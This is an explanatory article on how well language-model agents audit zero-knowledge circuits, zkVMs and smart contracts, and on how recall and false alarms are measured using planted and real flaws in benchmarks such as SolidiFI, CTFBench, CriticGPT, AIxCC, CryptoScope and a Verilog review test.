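# How well language-model agents find subtle flaws in cryptographic and smart-contract code

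## What a code audit looks for and how an auditor is scored

In a code audit, people who did not write a program review it for flaws that an attacker could use, then send the developers a list of what they found. Language models now do part of this work. An AI auditor reads the files, runs some tools and writes the list. If it reports no flaws, how much should that reassure anyone?

The question is most pressing for cryptographic code and smart contracts. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves funds by its own rules. The Ethereum project's *Introduction to smart contracts* explains that no user controls it once it is live and that transactions with it are irreversible. The project's guide to *Smart contract security* adds that developers usually cannot change the code after deployment and that owners rarely recover stolen assets. It recommends audits but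 warns that they "won't catch every bug".

The other kind is the software behind zero-knowledge proofs. These let one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. Blockchains use them for private payments and to check large computations without rerunning them. A flaw in this software can let someone prove a false statement. Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey paper), give the example of Orchard, the largest private pool of the cryptocurrency Zcash, where a flaw that could have allowed counterfeiting went undetected for years.

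### A missing line in a circuit

To prove that a computation ran correctly, a developer first writes it as a circuit. This is a set of polynomial equations, called constraints, over a finite field (roughly, whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime). The prover supplies a value for every variable, and the full set of values is the witness. The verifier accepts a proof that the witness satisfies the constraints. Here is a circuit that multiplies two numbers, in the circuit language Circom:

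```
signal input a;
signal input b;
signal output c;
c <-- a * b;    // compute c
c === a * b;    // require c to equal a times b
```

The line with the arrow tells the prover's software how to compute c, but only the line with the triple equals sign constrains a prover who uses different software. If the developer leaves that second line out, a dishonest prover can put any number in c. *Towards Fuzzing Zero-Knowledge Proof Circuits*, by Chaliasos, Al-Fath and Donaldson (2025), gives the example of a valid proof that 2 × 5 = 100. (Two of the three work at zkSecurity, a firm that audits such code.) A circuit that omits a condition it should enforce, so that invalid values pass, is called under-constrained.

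Nothing crashes when this happens. The honest software still computes 10, so every test that uses it passes. To find the flaw, a reviewer has to consider what a dishonest person could submit, which ordinary tests don't check. According to the same paper, automated tools that detect crashes would miss most flaws specific to these circuits.

Real cases are less obvious than a deleted line. In one example from the paper, a circuit adds two points on an elliptic curve. It needs the slope of the line through them, so it enforces slope × (x₂ − x₁) = y₂ − y₁. This constraint is not enough when the two points coincide, because it becomes slope × 0 = 0, which any slope satisfies. The prover can then control the answer. The circuit's developer had assumed that the two x-coordinates differ but had not enforced it. Missing range checks are a similar flaw, in which the circuit relies on a number being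 below some bound but has no constraint to enforce it.

A soundness bug lets a verifier accept a false statement as proved. A completeness bug makes the system reject a true statement or fail to produce a proof of it. The multiplier has a completeness bug if one line multiplies and the other adds. Honest provers then fail on nearly every input, though not when both inputs are 0 or both are 2, so someone will probably notice quickly. If both lines add, the error is harder to catch, because the circuit is consistent but proves the wrong thing, and only a reviewer who knows that the developer wanted a product can tell.

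Most publicly recorded bugs in systems built on SNARKs, a widely used family of short proofs, are soundness bugs. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) collected 141 vulnerabilities in such systems, of which 124 broke soundness, 14 broke completeness and 3 leaked private data. Of the 99 in circuits, 95 were under-constraint bugs. Most of the 141 came from audit reports, which the researchers searched for critical and high-impact findings. The proportions therefore reflect what auditors catch and rate as serious, and may not reflect how often developers make each kind of mistake.

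Many developers now avoid writing circuits by hand and instead use a zkVM, a virtual machine that runs an ordinary program and produces a short cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. The constraints then describe the machine's instructions, so a constraint missing from one instruction affects every program that uses that instruction. *ARGUZZ* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) presents a testing tool that imitates a cheating prover by corrupting the machine's execution, then checks whether the unmodified verifier rejects the resulting proof. In RISC Zero, a zkVM in production use, the verifier accepted a proof that the remainder of 7 divided by 5 is 0. The developers rated the bug critical, paid a $50,000 bounty and fixed it. RISC Zero had already been audited, so those audits gave too much reassurance.

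"Sound" has another meaning in Rust, the language many zkVMs are written in. Rust's *Behavior considered undefined* applies the word to code marked "unsafe", in which the programmer takes over some of the compiler's safety checks. Such code is sound if no ordinary, safe code that uses it can trigger undefined behavior, which includes memory errors such as reading through a dangling pointer. A zkVM can be free of these errors and still accept false proofs. An audit report on a Rust zkVM may use the word in both senses.

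### A rounding error in a contract

Accounting flaws in smart contracts are just as quiet. Take a vault, a contract that pools deposits and gives each depositor shares in the pool. Suppose it holds 300 tokens against 100 shares, so a share is worth 3 tokens. Contracts work in whole numbers, and division drops the remainder. The withdrawal code might read:

```
shares = amount * totalShares / totalTokens;
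burn(user, shares);
send(user, amount);
```

Suppose a user asks to withdraw 2 tokens. The first line computes 2 × 100 / 300, or two thirds of a share, which integer division rounds down to 0. The vault then pays out 2 tokens without destroying any shares. The other depositors bear the loss, and the user can repeat the withdrawal.

The fix is to round up and charge one share. The error is easy to miss because the same division is right in the deposit function. Someone who pays in 5 tokens has bought 1.67 shares, and the vault should issue 1. *ERC-4626* (Santoro, t11s and colleagues, 2021), the Ethereum standard for such vaults, advises rounding in the vault's favor, which means down when it issues shares for a deposit and up when it works out how many shares a withdrawal costs. To judge the line, a reviewer therefore has to know who gains from the remainder.

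Two tokens in this example means two of the smallest units that the contract can count, usually worth far less than the transaction fee. That makes it hard to judge how serious such a flaw is, and a wrong guess can be very expensive. On November 3, 2025, attackers used a rounding-direction error to take more than $100 million from Balancer, a trading system built from smart contracts. Trail of Bits, an audit firm that had reviewed Balancer's code, recounts the history in *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). In October 2021 the firm reported a problem with how one type of Balancer pool used a shared mathematics library, but marked it "undetermined severity" because it could not establish whether anyone could exploit it. In September 2022 it audited the type of pool that attackers later drained, but the library was outside the scope of that audit.

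A reader of the 2022 report would have needed to notice the scope section to know that the absence of a rounding finding was not evidence that the rounding was correct. Similarly, when an AI auditor reports no flaws, that result covers only the files the auditor read and the kinds of flaw it can recognize.

### Recall, precision and an incomplete list

To score an auditor, a tester needs code containing flaws that have already been located. The list of these flaws is the ground truth. Recall is the share of listed flaws that the auditor finds. Precision is the share of the auditor's reported flaws that are real, and the others are false alarms.

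Suppose the list has 20 flaws and the auditor files 30 reports, each about a different problem. Twelve of the reports match flaws on the list, so recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%. An expert checks all 30 and finds that 15 describe real flaws, so precision is 50% and the other 15 reports are false alarms. Whoever compiled the list had missed three of the 15 real flaws. A scorer who relies on the list alone counts those three as false alarms and puts precision at 12 out of 30, or 40%.

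*An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) presents an AI auditor called Heimdallr and scores it partly against the reports of public audit contests. Its developers checked by hand each finding that was missing from the contest report and counted it as real if they could confirm it. This is fairer than relying on the report alone, although the developers were judging their own tool. Recall has a related problem with no easy fix. If the tester in the example adds the three extra flaws to the list, recall becomes 15 out of 23, or 65%, but the total still excludes the flaws that both the auditor and the list missed.

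A third measure is the false positive rate. *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (2026) defines it in the standard way, as the share of clean items that a model wrongly flags. This works when the test is a set of code samples labeled flawed or clean, but not in an open-ended audit, where nobody can count the clean items. The Heimdallr paper also has a row with this name, but its figures are 100% minus precision (97.5% where precision is 2.5%, for instance), so the two papers' numbers are not comparable.

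The higher an auditor's recall, the more an empty report lowers the chance that the code is flawed. As a made-up example, suppose someone thinks a contract has a 50% chance of containing one serious flaw, and the auditor finds such flaws 60% of the time. After an empty report, the chance of a flaw falls to about 29% (0.2 divided by 0.7). With 90% recall, it falls to about 9%. False alarms make empty reports rarer, but they don't change these figures if they are equally likely on flawed and clean code. The calculation also assumes that the measured recall applies to the flaw in question. An auditor could reach 60% by finding every missing permission check and no rounding errors, and then its empty report would not be evidence that the rounding is correct.

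Recall also depends on how much code surrounds the flaw. Kolozyan and colleagues ran six conventional analysis tools, none of them a language model, on 70 real circuit flaws. When each flaw was isolated in a small circuit, at least one tool caught 32 of the 70 (46%). The original projects still compiled for 56 of the flaws. Of those 56, the tools together caught 20 (36%) in isolation and 11 (20%) in the original projects. The researchers left false alarms for later work, so there is no precision figure.

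### What exactly gets the score

An agent is a language model that works in a loop instead of returning one answer to one prompt. It reads the current state of the task, picks an action such as opening a file or running a test, and uses the result to choose the next one. An auditor agent works through a codebase this way and then reports the flaws it finds. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 papers on security agents and found that researchers use "agent" for anything from a single model with a tool to a team of models with separate roles. They also found that the papers' evaluation methods are often too different to compare.

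The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, instructions and a workflow. Some people call it a "harness", and usage is unsettled enough that Hugging Face published *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) to try to clarify the terms. The AI developer Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a test of an agent measures the model and the scaffold working together. A recall figure reported with only the model's name is therefore incomplete, because the same model could score quite differently in a different scaffold.

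Results also vary from run to run. If an agent has a 50% chance of finding a given flaw in each run, and the runs are independent, it has an 87.5% chance of finding it at least once in three runs. A tester who pools three runs will therefore report much higher recall than one who averages them, but the pooled results will also include the false alarms from all three.

Someone then has to decide whether a report matches a flaw on the list, which takes judgment. The 2021 Balancer finding identified the rounding problem but left open whether it was exploitable, so it is unclear whether it counts as a match. Large tests usually use a judge model, a language model that compares each report with the listed flaws. The Heimdallr team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare its tool's reports with published accounts of past attacks. Anthropic advises calibrating these models against human graders, and *Measuring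 Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis* (2026) describes judge models as widely used and known to be biased. A lenient judge raises both recall and precision, so high scores on both do not show that the judge is reliable.

### Five kinds of evidence

Planted flaws, which a tester puts into code on purpose, provide the cleanest ground truth because the tester knows where each one is. The tester can also make as many as the statistical analysis needs. If the flaws are new, the model cannot have seen the answers in training. However, planted flaws may not resemble the mistakes that developers make.

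Flaws from past audits and thefts are real by definition, but a model may have been trained on public write-ups of them, a problem known as contamination. A list of these flaws also omits any that nobody found.

A tester can instead run an agent on code that human auditors have just finished reviewing, which allows a direct comparison on a full-sized audit. The auditors' list of flaws is again incomplete, so someone has to check each extra finding from the agent.

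When an agent finds a previously unknown flaw in deployed code and the developers confirm it, there is no reference list of flaws to dispute, and contamination is much less of a worry. But such a discovery cannot be used to measure recall, because nobody knows how many other flaws the agent missed.

Kolozyan and colleagues surveyed 48 people who build or audit zero-knowledge systems, and 85% of the developers and 83% of the auditors said they use interactive language models. Only twelve respondents were auditors, so 83% is about ten people. Respondents found the models useful for confirming suspected flaws but weak at discovering new ones in circuits and proof systems. Still, more than 80% of each group expected AI auditing to outperform three quarters of security researchers within three years.

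## Tests with deliberately planted flaws

The quickest way to plant thousands of flaws is to have a program paste them in. In *How Effective are Smart Contract Analysis Tools?*, Ghaleb and Pattabiraman (2020), of the University of British Columbia, used a program called SolidiFI to insert 9,369 flaws of seven types into 50 real Ethereum contracts. They then tested six free scanners, all built by others, on these contracts. The scanners were conventional ones, which look for known patterns and don't use a language model.

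SolidiFI finds every place in a contract where a flaw would still compile, then plants a flaw there in one of three ways. It can paste in ready-made flawed code, such as a function that sends money before it updates the user's balance. (The recipient can call the function again before the update and withdraw more than they own, a flaw known as re-entrancy.) It can also replace a safe expression with an unsafe one, or remove a safeguard, such as the line that cancels a withdrawal when the payment fails. The researchers planted one type of flaw at a time, which works out at about 27 per contract, with contracts averaging 242 lines. Real contracts don't have so many flaws of one type, but this tested each scanner on many examples.

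Each scanner faced only the flaw types that it was supposed to detect. To score a hit, it had to report both the right line and the right type of flaw. Adding up the paper's counts gives these recall figures for the 2019–2020 versions of the scanners:

| Scanner | Planted flaws in scope | Recall, right line and type | Recall, right line only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slither | 5,434 | 82% | 98% |
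| Securify | 5,319 | 69% | 72% |
| Mythril | 8,033 | 43% | 48% |
| Oyente | 6,767 | 18% | 30% |
| SmartCheck | 6,767 | 13% | 44% |
| Manticore | 2,676 | 9% | 16% |

Recall depends heavily on the matching rule. SmartCheck flagged the right line for 1,237 of the 1,343 re-entrancy flaws but gave the wrong type every time, so its recall on them is 92% if only the line has to match and 0% if the type has to match too.

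False alarms were harder to count, because the original contracts might have contained flaws of their own. Ghaleb and Pattabiraman assumed that an alert was real if most of the scanners that covered that flaw type agreed on it. They checked up to 20 of the remaining alerts per scanner and flaw type by hand and scaled up the result. For example, if 40 alerts lacked majority support and 16 of the 20 they checked were wrong, they recorded 32 false alarms. They acknowledge that this method can only undercount false alarms, since scanners can agree on a mistake. Slither and Securify missed the fewest flaws but raised many false alarms. The researchers wondered whether Slither's perfect score on re-entrancy came from flagging too much.

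SolidiFI's contracts would need to be stripped of revealing names before anyone used them to test a language model. The paper's sample snippets define functions with names like `bug_reEntrancy` and `bug_tmstmp`. A scanner that works on code structure can ignore these names, but a language model could use them to identify the flaws without analyzing the code.

### Counting false alarms on separate, clean code

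In March 2025, Igor Gulamov of ZeroPool, a blockchain software developer, proposed *CTFBench*, a planted-flaw test designed for AI auditors. The test's name comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which security specialists hunt for a weakness that the organizers have hidden. Each test case is a small smart contract with exactly one planted flaw, and a second set of contracts has no flaws.

This second set avoids SolidiFI's difficulty, because any alert on it counts as false. It also gets around the problem that nobody can count the "clean items" in an open-ended audit. Gulamov divides by lines of code instead, and calls the result the overreporting index. A judge model, DeepSeek R1, reads each audit report three times and decides each time whether the report describes the planted flaw. It also counts the alerts on the clean contracts. The two scores are then:

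```
detection rate      = "yes" verdicts / (3 × flawed contracts)
overreporting index = false alarms / (3 × lines of clean code)
```

Suppose there are 20 flawed contracts and 2,000 lines of clean code. If the judge answers "yes" 45 times out of 60, the detection rate is 75%. If it counts 30 false alarms over its three passes, the index is 30 / 6,000, or one false alarm per 200 lines. At that rate, an auditor would raise about five false alarms on 1,000 lines of clean code, assuming the rate holds in larger contracts.

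A chart with these two scores as its axes shows each auditor as a point. If one auditor scores better than another on both, it is better for any user. Otherwise, the choice depends on how much the user minds false alarms.

The scoring has some gaps. False alarms count only on the clean contracts, so if an auditor files ten reports on a flawed contract and only one is correct, the other nine don't lower its score. The three passes repeat only the judging, so they even out the judge's inconsistency but not the auditor's. The false-alarm count also depends on the clean contracts having no flaws, which Gulamov says is guaranteed, but he doesn't explain how he established it. He shows the auditors' scores as points on the chart and gives no table of figures, so CTFBench is more useful as a method than as evidence of how well AI auditors performed in 2025.

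### Bugs written to slip past a reviewer

People can plant subtler flaws than a program can. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, mostly in Python. For each bug, the contractor also wrote the comment that a reviewer who caught it would have left, which served as the ground truth. Contractors could test their bugs against an AI critic, and were supposed to keep only those it missed at least once in three tries. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, but the researchers report that it still made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for the critics and for themselves.

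They used most of these bugs to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that writes code reviews, and held some back to test it. Contractors rated competing reviews of the same code, a "reward model" learned to predict their ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write reviews that the reward model scored highly. The test compared CriticGPT with ordinary ChatGPT and with human reviewers from the contractor pool. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Without knowing who or what had written each review, other contractors judged whether it mentioned the planted bug.

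CriticGPT and ChatGPT both caught substantially more planted bugs than the human reviewers did, and CriticGPT caught more than ChatGPT. The paper shows the exact rates only in a chart. Contractors preferred the models' reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, compared with 63% on code with naturally occurring errors.

This result applies to typical paid reviewers in 2024, and OpenAI was testing its own product. McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely outperform the models. They attribute the humans' lower scores mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries, then to the difficulty of the bugs. The code was also short, and the critics could not explore other files in a project, so CriticGPT was not an auditor agent in the sense used here.

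If an edited program looks edited, a model could find the bug by spotting the edit. To check for this, the researchers trained models to tell tampered code from untouched code. Small models struggled and larger ones did better, so the edits weren't obvious, but they might still help a strong model. The larger models may instead have just noticed the bugs.

The test had no set of bug-free code. Contractors instead rated whether each review contained an invented bug or a nitpick, a measure that combines false alarms with correct but trivial comments. The models' reviews contained such comments much more often than people's did. CriticGPT's rate was lower than ChatGPT's, and the rate for people working with CriticGPT was between those of CriticGPT alone and people alone.

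CriticGPT also came with a setting that traded missed bugs against spurious comments. A search procedure forces the model to quote a passage of the code and comment on it, generates several versions, keeps the best and repeats. After four rounds it has 28 candidate reviews, and it picks the one with the highest total:

```
total = reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages
```

Suppose one candidate review has two comments and a score of 1.0, while another has five comments and a score of 0.6. The short review scores higher with a bonus of 0.1 per comment, by 1.2 to 1.1, but the long one scores higher with a bonus of 0.2, by 1.6 to 1.4. The researchers tried four bonus levels, which gave CriticGPT's reviews about two, three, four or five comments on average. Longer reviews missed fewer problems but contained more spurious ones. This comparison used errors that ChatGPT had made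 itself and that a person had already caught, and it did not establish which bonus was best. In the same comparison, people working with CriticGPT achieved a better balance between missed and spurious problems than CriticGPT did alone at any setting.

### Planted flaws in full-sized projects

Unlike these tests, the AI Cyber Challenge required auditors to search large codebases. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran this two-year competition for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours on open-source projects written in C and Java.

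According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68% of the total, or 80% of those found). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 6 in C projects and 12 in Java projects, and supplied 11 patches for real flaws. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 22 planted flaws (37%), and DARPA (2024) reported a single real one, in the database software SQLite3. Some accounts of the final give 77% instead of 86% because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* put the number of planted flaws at 70, which the organizers later corrected to 63.

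The 86% counts a flaw as found if any of the seven systems found it. NYU Tandon's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big* credits the second-place system, Buttercup, with 28 flaws and 19 patches. If all 28 were planted, Buttercup found 44% of the planted flaws, and otherwise it found fewer. Anyone planning to run just one of these systems on their code should have expected a rate closer to 44% than to 86%.

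In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyzed the final using the organizers' database and the teams' code. Several of them work at Georgia Tech, which supplied members of the winning team. They report that most of the planted flaws were made by hand to avoid contamination, though modeled on past vulnerabilities. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), experts in the field made them. Of the 63 flaws, 33 could be anywhere in a project, and one project had 4.9 million lines. The other 30 were each in a recent code change of 163 to 1,407 lines, and the system was told which change.

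To prove it had found a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or misbehave in a way that automatic detectors could catch. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, explains that the organizers built the challenges on OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. All seven systems used fuzzing, and two relied on it almost entirely to find flaws, with language models in supporting roles. The scores therefore measure fuzzers combined with the mid-2025 models that the teams chose, with credits from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and they don't show what a language model would have found by reading the code.

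They also depend on how reliably the teams' software ran. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the points gap between teams to stability. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crippled two of the leading systems, and another team's system ran out of memory early on and never recovered. Even the winning system failed on every challenge from one Java library, without reporting an error. Some of the missed flaws were in code that a system never properly examined.

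Eight of the 48 scored challenges had no planted flaw. The organizers included them hoping the systems would find real flaws, so these challenges don't work as a test for false alarms. The competition instead cut a team's points on each challenge according to the share of its submissions that were wrong. The penalty was mild. A team with half its submissions wrong lost 6% of its points on that challenge, and one with 60% wrong lost 13%. For most teams, more than 80% of crash-triggering inputs were valid. The security firm Theori would have finished second without the penalty, but only 62% of its system's crash-triggering inputs were valid and only 32% of its patches were accurate.

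### What exists for cryptographic code

*CryptoScope* (Li, Ji and colleagues, August 2025) describes a system that helps language models find logic flaws in cryptographic code. The researchers, from Sichuan University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested it on 92 flawed code samples in 11 programming languages. Of these, 57% came from public records of real vulnerabilities and 30% from capture-the-flag contests. The researchers wrote the other 13%, about 12 samples, to deliberately violate cryptographic standards.

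CryptoScope has the model summarize each sample and either compare it with the relevant standard or work through a list of common weaknesses. The model then analyzes the sample again with related passages from a library of more than 12,000 notes on cryptography. CryptoScope is not an agent that explores a codebase. Li and colleagues wrote a reference explanation of the flaw in each sample and scored the model's explanation by how well it matched the reference.

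One of their measures is cosine similarity. A small language model turns each explanation into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

```
similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)
```

Texts on the same subject in similar words get a similarity score close to 1, which is a problem when a single word decides whether an audit is right. Suppose the reference explanation is "the code does not check the signature values' range, so an attacker can forge a signature", and a model answers "the code checks the signature values' range, so an attacker cannot forge a signature". The model has missed the flaw, but its answer could easily score as similar because the two sentences share almost all their words.

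Another measure, the semantic match rate, uses a judge model to decide whether the two explanations agree. The paper gives both, for each model alone and with CryptoScope:

| Model (2025 test) | Cosine similarity, alone → with CryptoScope | Semantic match, alone → with CryptoScope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70% → 73% | 76% → 83% |
| Qwen-Plus | 67% → 68% | 70% → 71% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% → 65% | 62% → 68% |
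| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% → 69% | 62% → 67% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 60% → 65% | 48% → 60% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 61% → 67% | 48% → 49% |

Without CryptoScope, the six models' scores span only 9 points in similarity but 28 in semantic match. With it, Claude 3 Haiku gained 7 points in similarity but only 1 in semantic match, which suggests that its answers sounded more like the references but weren't right much more often. The paper's main score, credibility, combines relevance, informativeness and soundness of reasoning. It rose for all six models with CryptoScope, including from 81 to 90 for DeepSeek-V3.

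None of these figures is a recall rate in the ordinary sense, and none measures false alarms. Every sample the paper describes had a flaw, so a model that called all cryptographic code broken would not be penalized. The paper also gives no separate score for the dozen planted flaws. Contamination is a concern too, because the library of notes includes 298 solutions to contest challenges, nearly a third of the samples are contest challenges, and the paper describes no check for overlap between the two.

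Contest challenges also contain planted flaws, since their designers write weak cryptography on purpose. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 150 of them for *AICrypto*, over 90% from 2023 or later, and tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model worked as an agent, with three attempts of up to 100 actions each. The best models beat human experts on multiple-choice questions about cryptography and came close to them on written proofs, but were well behind on the contest challenges. However, the task was to break the code and recover a secret message, starting from the information that a weakness existed, whereas an auditor has to decide whether there is one.

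As of early December 2026, no public test appears to have had cryptographers plant flaws in a proof system or a cryptographic library and count how many an AI auditor found. The AI Cyber Challenge included OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, among its projects, but Zhang and colleagues list no planted flaws in the scored OpenSSL challenge.

Some researchers plant errors in what a prover submits to test whether the proof software rejects them. These tests don't require a human or AI to find a flaw by reading the code. The cheating-prover tool from Hochrainer and colleagues exposed 11 bugs in three of the six zkVMs they tried. *Lie to Me* (2026) applies a similar idea to the compilers and other tools that turn programs into circuits. It feeds them false witnesses, and found 13 bugs, seven of which affected soundness. One of these earned a $70,000 bounty.

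The gap may exist partly because such a test is hard to grade. Mai, Tang and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?* with an AI system that audits written security proofs. They point out that a crash can confirm a software flaw, whereas judging a flaw in a proof takes expert reasoning. Their system relies on a list of reference flaws for each case and on experts to settle disputes. It audits mathematical arguments rather than code, but a missing constraint in a circuit doesn't cause a crash either.

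Experts who plant flaws for AI systems to find have mostly used other kinds of code. The AI Cyber Challenge's 86% recall is for C and Java flaws that a bad input can expose. Under its rules, a system would have earned no credit for noticing that a circuit accepts 2 × 5 = 100. If an AI audit of a zkVM finds nothing, the reader therefore has no recall figure from planted flaws to help judge how reassuring that result is. Firms in the field are working from real flaws instead. Chaliasos and Pham (2026) write in *AI meets Cryptography 1* that zkSecurity, which is developing an AI auditor called zkao, builds its benchmark through experiments such as scanning open-source cryptographic libraries.

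## Whether planted flaws predict performance on real ones

Suppose a tester hides 20 flaws in a program. A reviewer finds 16 of them, plus 12 real flaws that nobody planted. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, those 12 are about 80% of the real total, so the program started with about 15 and 3 are still there. Software engineers call this method error seeding and usually credit it to Harlan Mills of IBM, who described it in 1972. With S planted flaws, s of them found, and n real flaws found, the estimate is:

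```
real flaws = n × S / s = 12 × 20 / 16 = 15
```

The formula works only if the planted flaws are representative of real ones, as Cameron (2013) states outright in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*. Suppose the reviewer finds 80% of planted flaws but only 40% of real ones. Then the 12 real flaws found are out of 30, and 18 remain in the code. The reviewer's report would look the same if those 12 were 80% of the real flaws, so the tester can't tell from it which case is true.

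Testing a reviewer on 20 planted flaws also gives only a rough estimate of the share of flaws they find. A reviewer who finds 16 of the 20 could have a long-run rate from 56% to 94% (the 95% confidence interval). If the same reviewer finds 12 real flaws, the estimated total could be from about 13 to about 21, even if both kinds of flaw are equally easy to find.

An empty report needs a different calculation, because when n is 0 the formula gives 0 however bad the reviewer is. The tester can start with a prior guess and update it, assuming that recall on real flaws is the same as on planted ones. In the earlier example, the contract had a 50% chance of containing one serious flaw. An empty report lowers that chance to about 17% if recall on real flaws is 80%, but only to about 38% if it is 40%.

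### Real bugs and mutants in the same designs

The closest matched comparison of performance on planted and real flaws comes from hardware design. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, November 2026) is a test built on 114 small chip designs in Verilog, a language that specifies how signals change from one clock tick to the next. Each design has a written specification, a correct version and a buggy version. In 97 cases, the buggy version is an AI code generator's failed attempt to write the design. Engineers wrote the other 17 faults by hand. The "real" flaws are therefore mostly accidental AI mistakes, which are not quite the same as human developers' mistakes.

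Mahmud, of the University of Florida, gave twelve language models the specification and one version at a time. Each model could answer "correct" or "buggy", or abstain. The models had no tools and saw only a single module, so they acted as reviewers rather than auditor agents. They included Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best, and the much older Llama 3.3 70B.

For 42 of the designs there was also a mutant, which is a planted flaw made by one small mechanical change to the correct version, such as swapping an operator. Twelve models and 42 designs give 504 verdicts on each kind of flaw:

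| | Real AI-written bugs | Mutants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed version accepted as correct | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Correct version rejected as buggy | 22.0% | 20.6% |

The second row is a check on the first. The models rejected the correct versions about equally often in both conditions, as expected, because those versions were identical.

Recall is 94.4% on real bugs and 98.2% on mutants. The difference hardly affects the error-seeding estimate. If the model finds 12 real bugs, the estimated total is 12.7 with the real-bug recall and 12.2 with the mutant recall. The difference matters more to someone who relies on a clean verdict. If a design has a 50% chance of being buggy and the model calls it correct, the remaining chance of a bug is about 2% based on the mutant figures and about 7% based on the real ones.

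Mahmud checked the threefold difference in misses with McNemar's test, which is designed for paired data. It ignores the pairs where a model caught both flaws or missed both, and tests whether the remaining pairs split evenly, as coin flips would. The split was too uneven to be easily explained by chance (p < 0.001). However, the test treats the 504 pairs as independent, when they come from twelve models examining the same 42 designs, so one unusually hard bug could add twelve misses.

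Llama 3.3 70B alone accounts for 9 of the 28 misses on real bugs and 4 of the 9 on mutants. The other eleven models missed 19 real bugs and 5 mutants, so the gap doesn't depend on Llama. Ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than mutants, one missed the same number, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one mutant and no real bugs. The difference in overall accuracy was not significant for any single model after correcting for twelve tests. The evidence that mutants were easier is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were three times easier.

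Mahmud suggests that a mutant is easier to catch because it changes one visible token, while an AI-written bug is in code that a model generated to look right. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

Counting verdicts can also credit a model for flaws it didn't identify. GPT-4.1 rejected 59% of the correct designs in the full set, and flagging designs at random at that rate would have caught most bugs. When Mahmud made it write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, it rejected only 19% of the correct designs, but its miss rate rose from 2% to 9%. Some of its original recall evidently came from rejecting so many designs. Judge models and a human check found that 94% of all the correct "buggy" verdicts on the 114 designs named the actual defect, but Llama flagged 74% of the buggy designs and explained the defect in only 41%. The audit of explanations left out the mutants, so it is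 unknown whether counting only correctly explained catches would widen or narrow the gap.

### Wrong labels in the hardware test

Mahmud started with 120 designs and removed six after finding that their supposedly buggy versions had no bugs. Those versions had failed the tests because of how the simulator handles delays and start-up. For one of them, all twelve models had correctly said that the design was fine, but their answers were marked as misses.

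Those six designs accounted for 59 of the 118 misses in the original set. The models missed 8.2% of bugs with them included and 4.3% without them, so errors in 5% of the labels nearly doubled the measured miss rate. The bad labels also made most models seem to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one fine-tuned code generator, but all of those misses came from three mislabeled designs.

If one of the 42 designs is still mislabeled, up to twelve of the 28 misses could be false. Mutants can also be mislabeled, since a small change sometimes has no effect, but the tester at least knows exactly what changed. Mahmud checked the suspicious cases by hand and acknowledges that a formal equivalence check, which compares two designs on all inputs, would be more thorough.

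### From hardware to contracts and circuits

Hardware designs and the circuits in zero-knowledge proofs both describe relations between signals, and in both a wrong design can look ordinary. But the Verilog modules had 6 to 134 lines and came with a specification, while an auditor of a zkVM has far more code to read and often has to work out what the developers intended. Also, every real bug in the hardware test made a simulation give a wrong output. An under-constrained circuit gives the right output whenever the prover is honest, so this way of collecting bugs would have missed it.

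Familiarity with the code could also have widened the gap. Most of the correct versions came from a public benchmark that the models may have seen in training. A model that remembers the correct code might easily notice one changed token, but its memory might help less when the whole module is different. Models would not have this advantage on private code.

Mutants seem likely to be easier to find than real flaws in smart contracts and proof circuits too. The size of the gap is unknown, and nobody appears to have published the same matched comparison for either. Recall on subtle flaws could be much lower than 94%, so the gap could be much larger than in the hardware test.

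### The older debate about mutants

Software engineers were arguing about mutants long before language models could review code. A mutant is a copy of a program with a small deliberate change, such as a different operator. Engineers use mutants to grade test suites by checking whether any test fails on each one. They hope that tests that catch most mutants will also catch most real faults.

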